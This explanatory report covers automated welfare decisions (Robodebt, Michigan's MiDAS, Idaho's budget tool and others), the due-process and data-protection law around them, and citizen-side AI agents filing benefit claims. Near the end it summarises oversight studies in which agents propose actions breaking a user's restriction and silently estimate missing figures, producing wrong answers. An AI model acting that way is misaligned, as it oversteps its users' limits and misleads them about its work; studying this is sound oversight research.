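In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required officials to use actual fortnightly earnings. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that said the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March officials had turned the plan into a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. It also falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

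Most of this became public through a Royal Commission, an inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). She found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he never asked why the legal advice had apparently been reversed. Morrison rejected the finding.

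Recipients who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. Its first tier made numerous decisions against averaging while the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions. The department generally did not appeal these decisions, so no higher body ruled on the method. People who hadn't appealed went on paying debts that the tribunal would probably have cancelled.

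Holmes thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at the start of 2017, when it had become apparent that it was unfair and probably illegal. Alan Tudge, then the human services minister, instead used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which Holmes called an abuse of his power. In August 2018 a law firm, Clayton Utz, advised Social Services that averaging had no proper legal basis. The department left the advice in draft, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

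### *Amato*, *Prygodicz* and the second settlement

Deanna Amato, a council worker in Melbourne, had lost her tax refund to a debt of about A$2,750. After she sued, the department obtained her real pay records and dropped almost the entire claim. In November 2019, it agreed to Federal Court orders declaring the original debt invalid, because averaged income could not establish that she owed anything. Earlier that year, it had cancelled the debt of Madeleine Masterton, who had also sued, and so avoided a ruling in her case.

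Lawyers started a class action, *Prygodicz*, in the same month. The claimants wanted their money back and sued for negligence. In 2020 the government cancelled every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. The Conversation reports that the government agreed to repay the A$751 million and add A$112 million, described as interest. The court approved the settlement in June 2021.

The Royal Commission then disclosed thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked to reopen the settlement. They wanted to bring a claim against the government, alleging *misfeasance in public office* by five senior officials. This civil wrong requires an official to know that an act is unlawful and likely to cause harm, or to be reckless about both.

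The government settled again in September 2025, for up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier payment. Of this, A$475 million was for compensation, up to A$60 million for running the settlement scheme and A$13.5 million for legal costs. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, the attorney-general, Rowland, said it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Beach approved it on 23 June 2026 and allowed A$35 million of the compensation to go to the company that had funded the appeal.

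People from whom the government collected a debt based wholly on income averaging can claim A$1,750 without proving harm. People who never paid their debt can get A$1,000 if they show it caused them a loss. Both groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Where a debt contributed to someone's death, that person's partner and close relatives can also claim if they became mentally ill as a result. People get nothing if the department calculated their debt from income figures they supplied in reply to its letter.

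Claimants had to register, which the first settlement hadn't required. SBS reported that about 125,000 people registered. Even if all of them had received unlawful debts, they would be fewer than a third of the 433,000. The lawyers running the scheme expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to begin paying individual claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

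### What Australia has changed

The commission made 57 recommendations. It called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions that would give people an easy way to seek a review and a plain explanation of the process, and let independent experts inspect the rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor such systems, as The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reported.

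The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, in late 2023 and consulted on the framework a year later. Neither the framework nor the monitoring body appears to have become law by late 2026. Parliament replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in 2024, and the same reform revived the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body on government decision-making that Holmes had wanted back.

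A narrower rule, from a separate review of privacy law, takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal public bodies, will have to say in their privacy policies if software uses personal information in decisions that significantly affect people. Had it applied during Robodebt, recipients would have learned that a program was involved, but not that its arithmetic was unlawful.

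### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Until August 2015, MiDAS could find someone guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The 2023 appeals court ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, reproduced on FindLaw, explains how the system worked.

An investigation began when a former employer disputed a claim, or when MiDAS flagged someone's benefits as inconsistent with their wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS spread each total evenly over 13 weeks. In an example from the dissenting judge, a woman receives unemployment benefits in January, starts a job in March and earns $1,300 by the end of the month. MiDAS would have treated her as earning $100 every week since the start of January, including the weeks when she was unemployed.

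MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. Some answers automatically led to a finding of fraud, as did failing to reply. Many recipients had stopped claiming benefits months or years earlier. The UIA sent the questionnaire to an online account they no longer opened, sometimes with a generic email telling them to look there, or posted it to an old address. The fraud finding became final if they didn't protest it within 30 days.

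At the time, Michigan law allowed a penalty of four times any overpayment of $500 or more. A supposed overpayment of $2,000 could become a debt of $10,000, plus interest. The UIA could take the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

Teddy Broe stopped receiving unemployment benefits in 2013. In July 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) decided that he had been ineligible and demanded more than $8,000, including penalties and interest. It had sent its messages to an online account he wasn't using, so he didn't protest until April 2015, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The UIA took his tax refunds in May 2015 and at first rejected his appeal as too late.

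Grant Bauserman did reply in time. The UIA told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested through its website. The agency still seized his tax refund the following June, before it had properly considered what he sent. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to all his benefits and had concealed nothing. Both men eventually got their money back.

### How often MiDAS was wrong

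The 93% error rate often cited for MiDAS applies only to the cases in the state's first review. That review covered 22,427 of about 53,600 fraud cases, and the computer alone had decided all 22,427 (Associated Press, 2017).

The final review covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases the computer had decided alone, and 44% of the 22,589 cases the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 cases, or 70%. The state refunded $20.8 million.

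Both error rates concern the finding of fraud. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA), in most of the reversed cases the person had been overpaid but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. The agency's earlier figures make this claim hard to assess. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement to averaged quarterly wages. Unless the employer supplied weekly figures, the UIA couldn't show that the person in such a case had worked in the weeks they claimed for, so it had no sound proof of an overpayment either.

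Involving staff clearly helped, although the cases they handled may have been different to begin with. But a 44% reversal rate is still very high for fraud accusations. An official who sees the same averaged wages and unanswered questionnaire has little more evidence than the computer used.

### The lawsuits over MiDAS

Bauserman sued the UIA in September 2015, and Broe joined him. The state argued that they already had other remedies because they could appeal the decisions about their benefits. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court disagreed, four to three. It held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. The court reasoned that a benefits appeal couldn't compensate someone for losing their property without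 a fair process. Two of the three dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes allowed courts to award damages, but thought this case didn't meet it.

About 40,000 workers could sue as a result, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). Three months later, the state agreed to settle the class action for $20 million. A judge approved the deal in January 2024, and just over 3,000 people were eligible. Most of the people MiDAS had wrongly labelled as fraudsters therefore got no compensation from the settlement.

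A second group, led by Patti Jo Cahoo, sued in federal court in March 2017 to make individual officials and private contractors pay. Two companies were still defendants in 2021: FAST Enterprises, which had built MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions, which had managed the project and advised the state on it. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to dismiss the claims against either company.

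CSG had recommended spreading wages evenly when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied reliable figures. It had also told the UIA to make the questionnaire clearer, but the UIA ignored this advice. FAST argued that it had only followed the state's instructions in good faith. The judge didn't accept this, partly because Michigan law already required the UIA's representatives to examine claims, and a computer program is not a representative. FAST had also promised that its software would comply with the law. A provider of AI agents that makes the same promise could find it equally hard to blame its customer.

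American officials have *qualified immunity*, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In 2023 the appeals court granted it to the last two officials still being sued, former UIA director Sharon Moffett-Massey and policy chief Stephen Geskey. The state had taken money from the four remaining claimants months or years after sending them notices that explained how to appeal, rather than cutting off benefits they were still receiving. The majority knew of no earlier case in which a court had ruled against such a process.

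The dissenting judge would have let a jury decide, because the claimants said the notices never reached them and didn't explain the accusation properly. The majority also criticized MiDAS, writing that it "does not make sense to empower a computer program to make fraud findings" that require it to assess someone's intent. But they thought the result would have been the same if staff had done everything by hand. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending then, and no verdict against either company appears to have followed.

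### Who answered for it, and how long it took

In both places taxpayers bore almost the entire cost. Beach thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to hold the Australian government liable for its officials' conduct, either as their employer or under ordinary agency law. Proving that the officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law would have been harder. The government settled, so no court decided whether they had.

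A separate inquiry by Australia's public service commissioner found in 2024 that 12 current or former officials had breached the service's code of conduct, including two department heads who had left by then. Holmes had also recommended investigations by bodies including the police and the anti-corruption commission, in a sealed chapter of her report. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* says that all of these investigations had finished by the time the government released the chapter, but no criminal conviction appears to have resulted. In Michigan, the state moved Moffett-Massey to "special projects" in January 2017.

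This contrasts with how the two governments treated citizens. Michigan charged people four times the disputed sum for not answering a questionnaire. The officials who approved the questionnaire paid no damages, although the US Department of Labor concluded that automated fraud findings violated federal rules. Officials need some protection, or few would risk approving any new system. But when neither they nor the contractors are likely to pay, the state itself has to be liable. The Michigan Supreme Court's ruling therefore matters more to citizens than the one in *Cahoo*.

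Redress was slow even for people who won. Bauserman recovered his seized refund within a few months, but the settlement did not receive final approval until more than eight years after he sued. An Australian who paid a false debt in 2016 could get the money back starting in 2020, a share of the first settlement in 2022, and perhaps compensation for psychiatric illness in 2028. Refunds reached far more people than compensation did, because both governments eventually reversed cases in bulk, including for people who had never appealed.

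### When both records are correct

Using an AI agent to fill in forms more accurately would not have prevented Robodebt. The recipient in the A$6,500 example reported correctly every fortnight, and would have received the same false debt if an agent had filed those reports.

The parent who earns £600 a fortnight could have this problem too. Suppose a different benefit form asks for the wages received in each calendar month. With 26 paydays a year, the parent receives £1,200 in ten of the months and £1,800 in the other two. The agent correctly reports these figures on the form and £15,600 on the parent's tax return. A benefit office that averages the annual figure gets £1,300 a month, so the parent seems to have underreported wages by £100 in each of ten months. At 55p for each £1, the apparent overpayment is £550. The parent also seems to have overreported by £500 in each of the other two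 months, which cancels this out exactly, but a program that searches only for underreported wages would not count those months. With a fourfold penalty added, the parent would owe £2,750.

Agents may also create mismatches. One might copy an employer's legal name from a payslip onto the tax return but use its trading name on the benefit claim, a difference that was enough to make Robodebt count one job twice. Or the parent may switch to an agent that rounds wages differently. A mismatch like this doesn't show that the citizen was dishonest, especially if they never saw the figures. Before claiming any money from them, a public body should check whether both records could be true. To allege fraud, it also needs evidence of what the citizen knew, which a mismatch alone doesn't provide.

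An agent could save each payslip and note which weeks it covers. The person in the Robodebt example could then have answered the department's letter in minutes. But an agent that replied to Michigan's questionnaire might have chosen the nearest available answer and triggered a fraud finding, so the citizen should approve any reply to an accusation. Someone also has to see the questions, and an agent whose mandate ended with Broe's benefits would no longer have been checking his account when they arrived.

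## What the law requires of automated decisions

Grant Bauserman could sue Michigan because its constitution, like the federal one, forbids the state from taking people's property without due process of law. American courts worked out what due process requires in benefits cases in the 1970s, when caseworkers made the decisions, and they now apply the same tests to decisions made by software. An Australian court has considered whether a computer-generated letter counts as a decision. The European Union and Britain have rules specifically for automated decisions.

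### A hearing before the money stops

In 1968, New York City could end someone's welfare payments once a caseworker and a supervisor agreed that the person no longer qualified. The city sent the recipient a letter with its reasons and allowed seven days to ask a more senior official for a review, which was only in writing. If that official agreed, payments stopped at once, and the recipient could have a full hearing only afterwards.

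In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The Court reasoned that recipients have nothing else to live on, so someone who loses payments by mistake may be desperate long before winning an appeal, and has to look for food and rent money when they need to prepare their case. The state must give recipients notice with detailed reasons and let them speak to the official who decides, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer. The official must not have made the original decision, and must give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing. Written statements were not enough, partly because most recipients lacked the education to write them effectively.

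Justice Black objected in his dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed had no right to the money, and that it often couldn't recover the payments. The majority accepted that hearings would cost more, but thought the state could limit the expense by holding them quickly.

Six years later, however, the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to two in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) that George Eldridge had no right to an oral hearing before his disability benefits were stopped. He had received them since 1968. A state agency sent him a questionnaire, got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it thought he had recovered. He wrote back that the agency had misdescribed his condition, but his benefits were stopped anyway.

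The Court set out three factors that judges still use. The first is what the person stands to lose. The second is how likely the existing procedure is to cause a wrongful loss, and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk. The third is the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost. The Court found that all three weighed against Eldridge. It reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. Doctors' written reports are usually reliable, and he had been able to answer the agency's reasons in writing. Hearings for everyone would also have been expensive. Justice Brennan replied that Eldridge had meanwhile lost his home and furniture, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

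### Weighing a £40 check

A benefit office could use the three factors to decide whether an official should check each repayment demand before it goes out. Suppose that 8% of the demands its software produces are wrong, that a check would reduce this to 3%, and that each wrong demand costs the recipient £3,850. Checking would then save recipients an average of £192.50 per demand ((0.08 − 0.03) × £3,850). If each check costs £40, the saving is nearly five times the cost, and it would still exceed the cost if checks prevented only 11 wrong demands in every 1,000.

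Courts do not require this calculation. *Mathews* treats cost as one consideration among others and gives substantial weight to officials' good-faith judgement that their procedure is fair. The two sides gave the Court error rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted, and the Court found such figures relevant but not decisive. The 8% in the example also depends on which cases the office counts. If it counts only successful appeals, it will miss the demands that people paid because they were frightened or didn't understand them.

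Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, objected that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected the values behind due process, including dignity. People who have no say in a decision about their own lives lose some self-respect even if the decision is correct, but the three *Mathews* factors count only the harm from wrong decisions. If the £40 could pay either for an official to read the file alone or for a phone call to the parent, and both would reduce errors to 3%, the factors would give no reason to prefer the call.

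The value of dignity is hard to measure, and many claimants would probably prefer a correct answer today to a conversation in six weeks. Mashaw's objection is more persuasive when the office suspects fraud, because officials are then judging the person's honesty and ought to hear their explanation.

Circumstances have also changed since the 1970s. *Adaptable Due Process* argues that courts may need to weigh the factors again for welfare. Recipients find automated eligibility decisions hard to challenge, are less likely to get a free lawyer, and may risk their jobs by missing work for a hearing.

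### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities who could otherwise live in an institution. Each year an assessor records what help a person needs, and software turns the answers into a budget. For one woman, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted the total for other needs. When the state cut people's budgets in 2011, it refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page from the ACLU of Idaho, which represents them.

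In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho examined how the state had built the tool. The state started with 3,512 records but used only 733, about a fifth, largely because many of the others contained errors or gaps. One record gave a participant's budget as $24 million. A programme manager estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the budget the tool set, but the state had never checked how many did. It also hadn't recalculated the tool every year, though it knew it should. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget. The judge replied that this could be true even if hundreds of participants had budgets too small for their needs.

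Those people depended on the appeal process, which was also poor. Managers could raise a budget only if someone's "health and safety" required it, but neither the legislature nor the department had defined that phrase, and managers didn't explain their refusals. A few points on the assessment could change a budget by thousands of dollars, yet people could not use the booklet containing their scores at the hearing because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state assumed that somebody would volunteer to help them appeal.

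Until the state abolished the practice, officials reconsidered the tool's figures on request, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. People with good grounds for complaint were probably more likely to ask, so the tool's overall error rate may have been lower, but the figure still suggests that human review was worth having.

The court held that both the tool and the appeal process violated due process. It gave the state 90 days to submit plans for improving the tool and testing it regularly, defining "health and safety", and letting people use the booklet in appeals. The state also had to plan how to find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut. The court rejected the state's draft notice too, because an assessor could tick a box to say they had "verified" a change without explaining how.

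Replacing the tool has taken much longer. In a settlement, the state agreed to replace it, with a target of 2019, but then missed a court deadline of June 2022. It had chosen a new assessment whose publisher refused to let claimants see the manual. The court ruled for the claimants, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho. In March 2025, the US District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt and ordered it to pay the claimants' lawyers for a year of monitoring (*K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2025). In a November 2025 update, the ACLU of Idaho wrote that the state still had no fair new system. The settlement does let people go back to the budget they had before the tool if it was higher.

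### Care hours in Arkansas and teachers' scores in Houston

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help at home a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state's human services department switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups and set the hours for each group. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Lawyers for people who had lost hours found that the software handled both diabetes and cerebral palsy incorrectly.

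Bradley Ledgerwood and others sued. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from using the algorithm on them. In 2018 a trial judge banned its use altogether because the department had not properly told the public about the new method before adopting it. The rulings got people their hours back but did not settle whether the algorithm itself was fair. The department could have followed the proper procedure and adopted the same formula again, with the same errors. It moved to a different system in 2019.

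Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept its method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate the scores. The district was reluctant to correct an error in one teacher's score because doing so could change everyone else's.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The judge rejected their argument that the method was too irrational to use. He thought SAS, the company that calculated the scores, could keep its method secret, but the district might then have to stop basing dismissals on the scores. The parties settled that October, and the district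 agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

Secrecy did more harm than complexity in both Idaho and Houston. The Idaho formula was a long sum that an accountant could have checked in an afternoon if the state had released it.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that public bodies keep a dossier on every AI system they use in an official action, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Some updates would count as a change in the rules and require a new procedure. Judges would defer to public bodies that had audited their systems to a set standard. US federal bodies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact, so reusing one audit for many decisions is attractive. In Idaho, an audit would have exposed the discarded records before anyone lost care. But an audit measures how a tool performs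 across a group, so someone with a wrong score still needs to see and challenge their own figures.

### A letter that was not a decision

All these cases rested on the assumption that the state had decided something. In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a Mr Pintarich, who owed it tax and interest, agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43. According to the letter, this figure included the interest. An official had typed some details into a program that generated the letter from a template, and had not read the result. Pintarich paid on time. The office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

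In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court ruled two to one against the taxpayer. The majority held that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had never concluded that the office should waive the interest, so the letter telling the taxpayer it would be waived was not a decision. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the law had to recognise that computers increasingly produce decisions without a human mental process, and that a taxpayer who receives a plain official letter should be able to rely on it.

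Many Australian lawyers agreed with Kerr. A taxpayer sees only the letter and cannot know what the official was thinking. The ruling also gives a public body some reason not to read what its software sends, since it may be able to disown the result. The larger worry concerns fully automated systems. Courts review decisions, and if a refusal involves no mental process, a public body could argue that there is no decision for the claimant to challenge.

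Legislation can make it clear that a claimant can appeal an automated decision. Australian social security law treats the output of an approved program as the decision of the department's head. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make a benefit decision if an official is responsible for its operation. Each of these rules covers only the decisions named in its statute.

### Article 22 and the European rulings

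The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) takes the opposite approach from *Pintarich*, giving people more protection when no human was involved. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards.

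A benefit office will usually need the third exception. Germany's Social Code, for example, permits fully automated decisions if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. The office must still consider any relevant facts the person has reported that the program would miss.

In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for public bodies to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's score, and a bank had then decided to refuse her a loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a benefit office whose staff nearly always follow a risk score.

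In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found her credit too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result from her data. A formula she couldn't understand would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

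The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 of the GDPR so that it would list when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A company could then automate a contract decision even if a human could have made it. The change does not appear to have become law by late 2026. It would make little difference to benefit offices, which already rely on national legislation.

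### Britain's replacement rules

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026, generally permit significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as automated if there was no meaningful human involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

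Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information. The organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or contract. A disability claim would therefore get more protection than a claim based only on earnings. For an ordinary earnings claim, it is now up to the citizen to object after the computer has decided. British courts can take account of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but don't have to follow it.

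Older public law may help more. In *Johnson* (2020), four working mothers challenged the way Universal Credit counted their wages. Their monthly payday sometimes moved because of a weekend or bank holiday, so the software counted two months' pay in one assessment period and none in another. Their benefit swung by hundreds of pounds although their salaries hadn't changed. The Court of Appeal held that the government had acted irrationally by refusing to fix this. The employers' figures were correct and the program worked as designed, so a human who repeated its calculation would have found nothing wrong.

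### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation when certain high-risk AI systems contribute to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if an official made the final choice. The high-risk list includes systems that public bodies use to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim essential benefits, but not systems used for ordinary tax assessments.

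The right to an explanation in Article 86 is due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, including the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, but they did not change the date for Article 86. A public body could argue that the right covers no systems until the classification rules take effect, so claimants may not be able to count on an explanation before December 2027.

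Even then, a lot of the software that calculates benefits will remain outside the Act, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The averaging behind Robodebt probably fits that description. The GDPR covers such software because it refers to automated processing of any kind. If a simple formula wrongly stops a claimant's benefit, the claimant will therefore do better under the GDPR than under the Act.

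### A correct decision on a wrong filing

These rules all concern what the public body does with a claim. In the £3,850 example, the mistake was already in the filing, and the benefit office's software correctly calculated the award for someone who earns £600 a month. If the office had explained its decision, it would have told the parent, accurately, that it had used the earnings they declared.

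Suppose the office later discovers the true wage and its software generates a demand for £3,850. Under Britain's new rules, the parent can contest the demand and ask for a human to review it. If an official reads the payslips and reaches the same figure, the parent still owes the whole sum, despite having received every safeguard in the Act.

An American hearing would go much the same way. *Goldberg* and *Mathews* protect people against losing money through a mistaken decision, but here the law allows the office to recover the money. The parent can still ask for a waiver or bring a claim against the provider, but those remedies don't depend on how the office made its decision.

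These rules help even less when an agent has wrongly told a parent not to claim a benefit. The parent can't use the right to human intervention to recover the months of benefit they missed, because that right applies to decisions and nobody made one.

The parent's lawyer could argue that *SCHUFA* also applies to the agent's provider. The court treated the credit agency's score as a decision because the bank relied on it, and the benefit office likewise relied on the agent's £600. The comparison seems weak because SCHUFA was predicting how someone would behave, while the agent was reporting a fact on the parent's behalf. An agent that decides a parent is ineligible and files nothing is closer to *SCHUFA*, because it has assessed the parent's circumstances and the result may cost the parent £385 a month. If Article 22 applied and the parent had consented to the assessment, the provider would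 have to offer human review. No court appears to have decided whether Article 22 applies to an agent's provider.

The US constitutional argument fails against a private provider because due process binds only government, but it might still apply to a claim form that the government designed. Under *Mathews*, courts consider the risk of error "through the procedures used", and the Idaho court included mistakes made before the software ran, such as assessors copying scores wrongly. The Idaho case differs in that the assessors worked for a state contractor, whereas the parent chose the agent. But if an office accepts filings from agents and knows that they often confuse fortnightly with monthly pay, a court could reasonably ask why its form doesn't include a box for the pay period, which would cost far less than £40 a case.

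### When both sides use software

Suppose the office's software flags £600 a month as unusually low for the parent's occupation and sends a message asking whether the figure is right. The agent checks the same payslip, sees £600 and answers yes. The office records that the claimant has confirmed their earnings. Formally, the parent has had notice and a chance to respond, although neither they nor any official has thought about the figure. If the debt is discovered a year later, the confirmation will make the parent look more careless, or even dishonest.

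The law treats the state and the citizen unequally here. Pintarich could not hold the tax office to a letter that its official hadn't read, but the parent will probably be bound by a claim they haven't read. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the majority in *Pintarich* was interpreting what a decision is, and a claim is a different kind of act. But they are hard to defend together. The tax office wrote its own template and could have told staff to read the letters, while the parent had no control over how the agent read a payslip. If a public body isn't bound by output its staff haven't read, the parent should at least be able to argue that an unread confirmation is no evidence of what they knew.

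Agents may also weaken an argument that helped welfare recipients win in *Goldberg*. The Court required oral hearings partly because most recipients couldn't write effectively or pay someone to do it for them. A government could now reply that anyone with a phone can produce a competent letter, so written procedures are enough. But the Court also reasoned that a written statement can't adapt to what the official seems to find important, and that it is a poor way to judge whether someone is telling the truth. A letter written by an agent makes truthfulness even harder to judge, because the official can't tell which parts come from the claimant.

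Software on the citizen's side could make some rights more useful. An agent with the formula and the data could repeat an official calculation in seconds, which the Houston teachers could never do. It could catch a wrong threshold or a wage the office had counted twice. But it would not have caught the parent's overpayment, because it would also have started from £600.

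## Notice, correction and appeal when an agent has filed

The mistake would have cost nothing if somebody had corrected the parent's £600 before the agent submitted it. Once the benefit office accepted the claim, the debt grew by £385 a month. After that, the parent's chances of stopping it depended on notices, deadlines and appeals that governments designed for people who fill in their own forms and open their own letters.

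### Confirming the facts before submission

A benefit form may have dozens of boxes, but a few facts usually decide the amount, such as what a household earns, how often the wages arrive and who lives there. The citizen is a better source for these facts than any software, so an agent could ask them to confirm these and put the rest on a longer screen for anyone who wants it. Researchers have recently tested whether people notice errors when they approve an agent's work, but not with government forms.

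Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or reject actions an agent proposed. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set at the start. In the paper's example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file containing the raw invoices.

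Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt describing the next action approved 55% of the forbidden requests. They approved 43% when the screen gave the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also showed the original restriction and a log of every earlier step. They approved 24% when a fourth screen gave the same facts as the log but summed up the consequence in a sentence. The last two screens differed by only ten requests out of 120, which could be chance. People took about twice as long with the summary as with the ordinary prompt (33 seconds against 16) and rejected slightly more legitimate requests.

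These volunteers had reason to be suspicious because half of what they saw was forbidden. A parent whose agent has been right for eleven months will probably look less closely.

Wrong numbers may be harder to catch than forbidden actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In one task, an agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

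In the second study, people judged the agent's finished answers. They recognised 65% of the wrong ones with a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but only 39% with a flowchart of its steps. The questions differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. But several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. In the last study, people found errors faster with an improved display but were not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

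*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem among 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent. They were often highly confident while missing "silent defects", faults that produce no visible failure. The £600 is such a fault because it matches the payslip and the form accepts it.

The timing of the agent's requests also matters. In a small study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of the eight participants were unsure when to check an agent's work, even though they could take over its screen at any time. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people overseeing an agent tended to accept its choices, but almost always examined them when it explicitly asked them to, for instance before placing an order. An agent that always stops and asks the parent to check before it submits should therefore work better than one that invites the parent to watch.

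Better still, the agent could ask a question without showing its own answer. People can answer "How often do your wages arrive?" if they know their own payday, without having to spot that the period is wrong in "monthly earnings: £600". If the claimant answers "every two weeks" and the agent has recorded monthly pay, the software can stop the filing. Nobody appears to have tested this on benefit claims, and it would fail if the agent asked thirty such questions, because people would start answering without thinking. For a monthly report, the agent could ask only about facts that might have changed.

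Even with the best screen in the experiments, volunteers approved about a quarter of the requests they should have rejected, so a tap on "approve" is weak evidence that a citizen noticed an error and let it through.

### Labels, copies and logs

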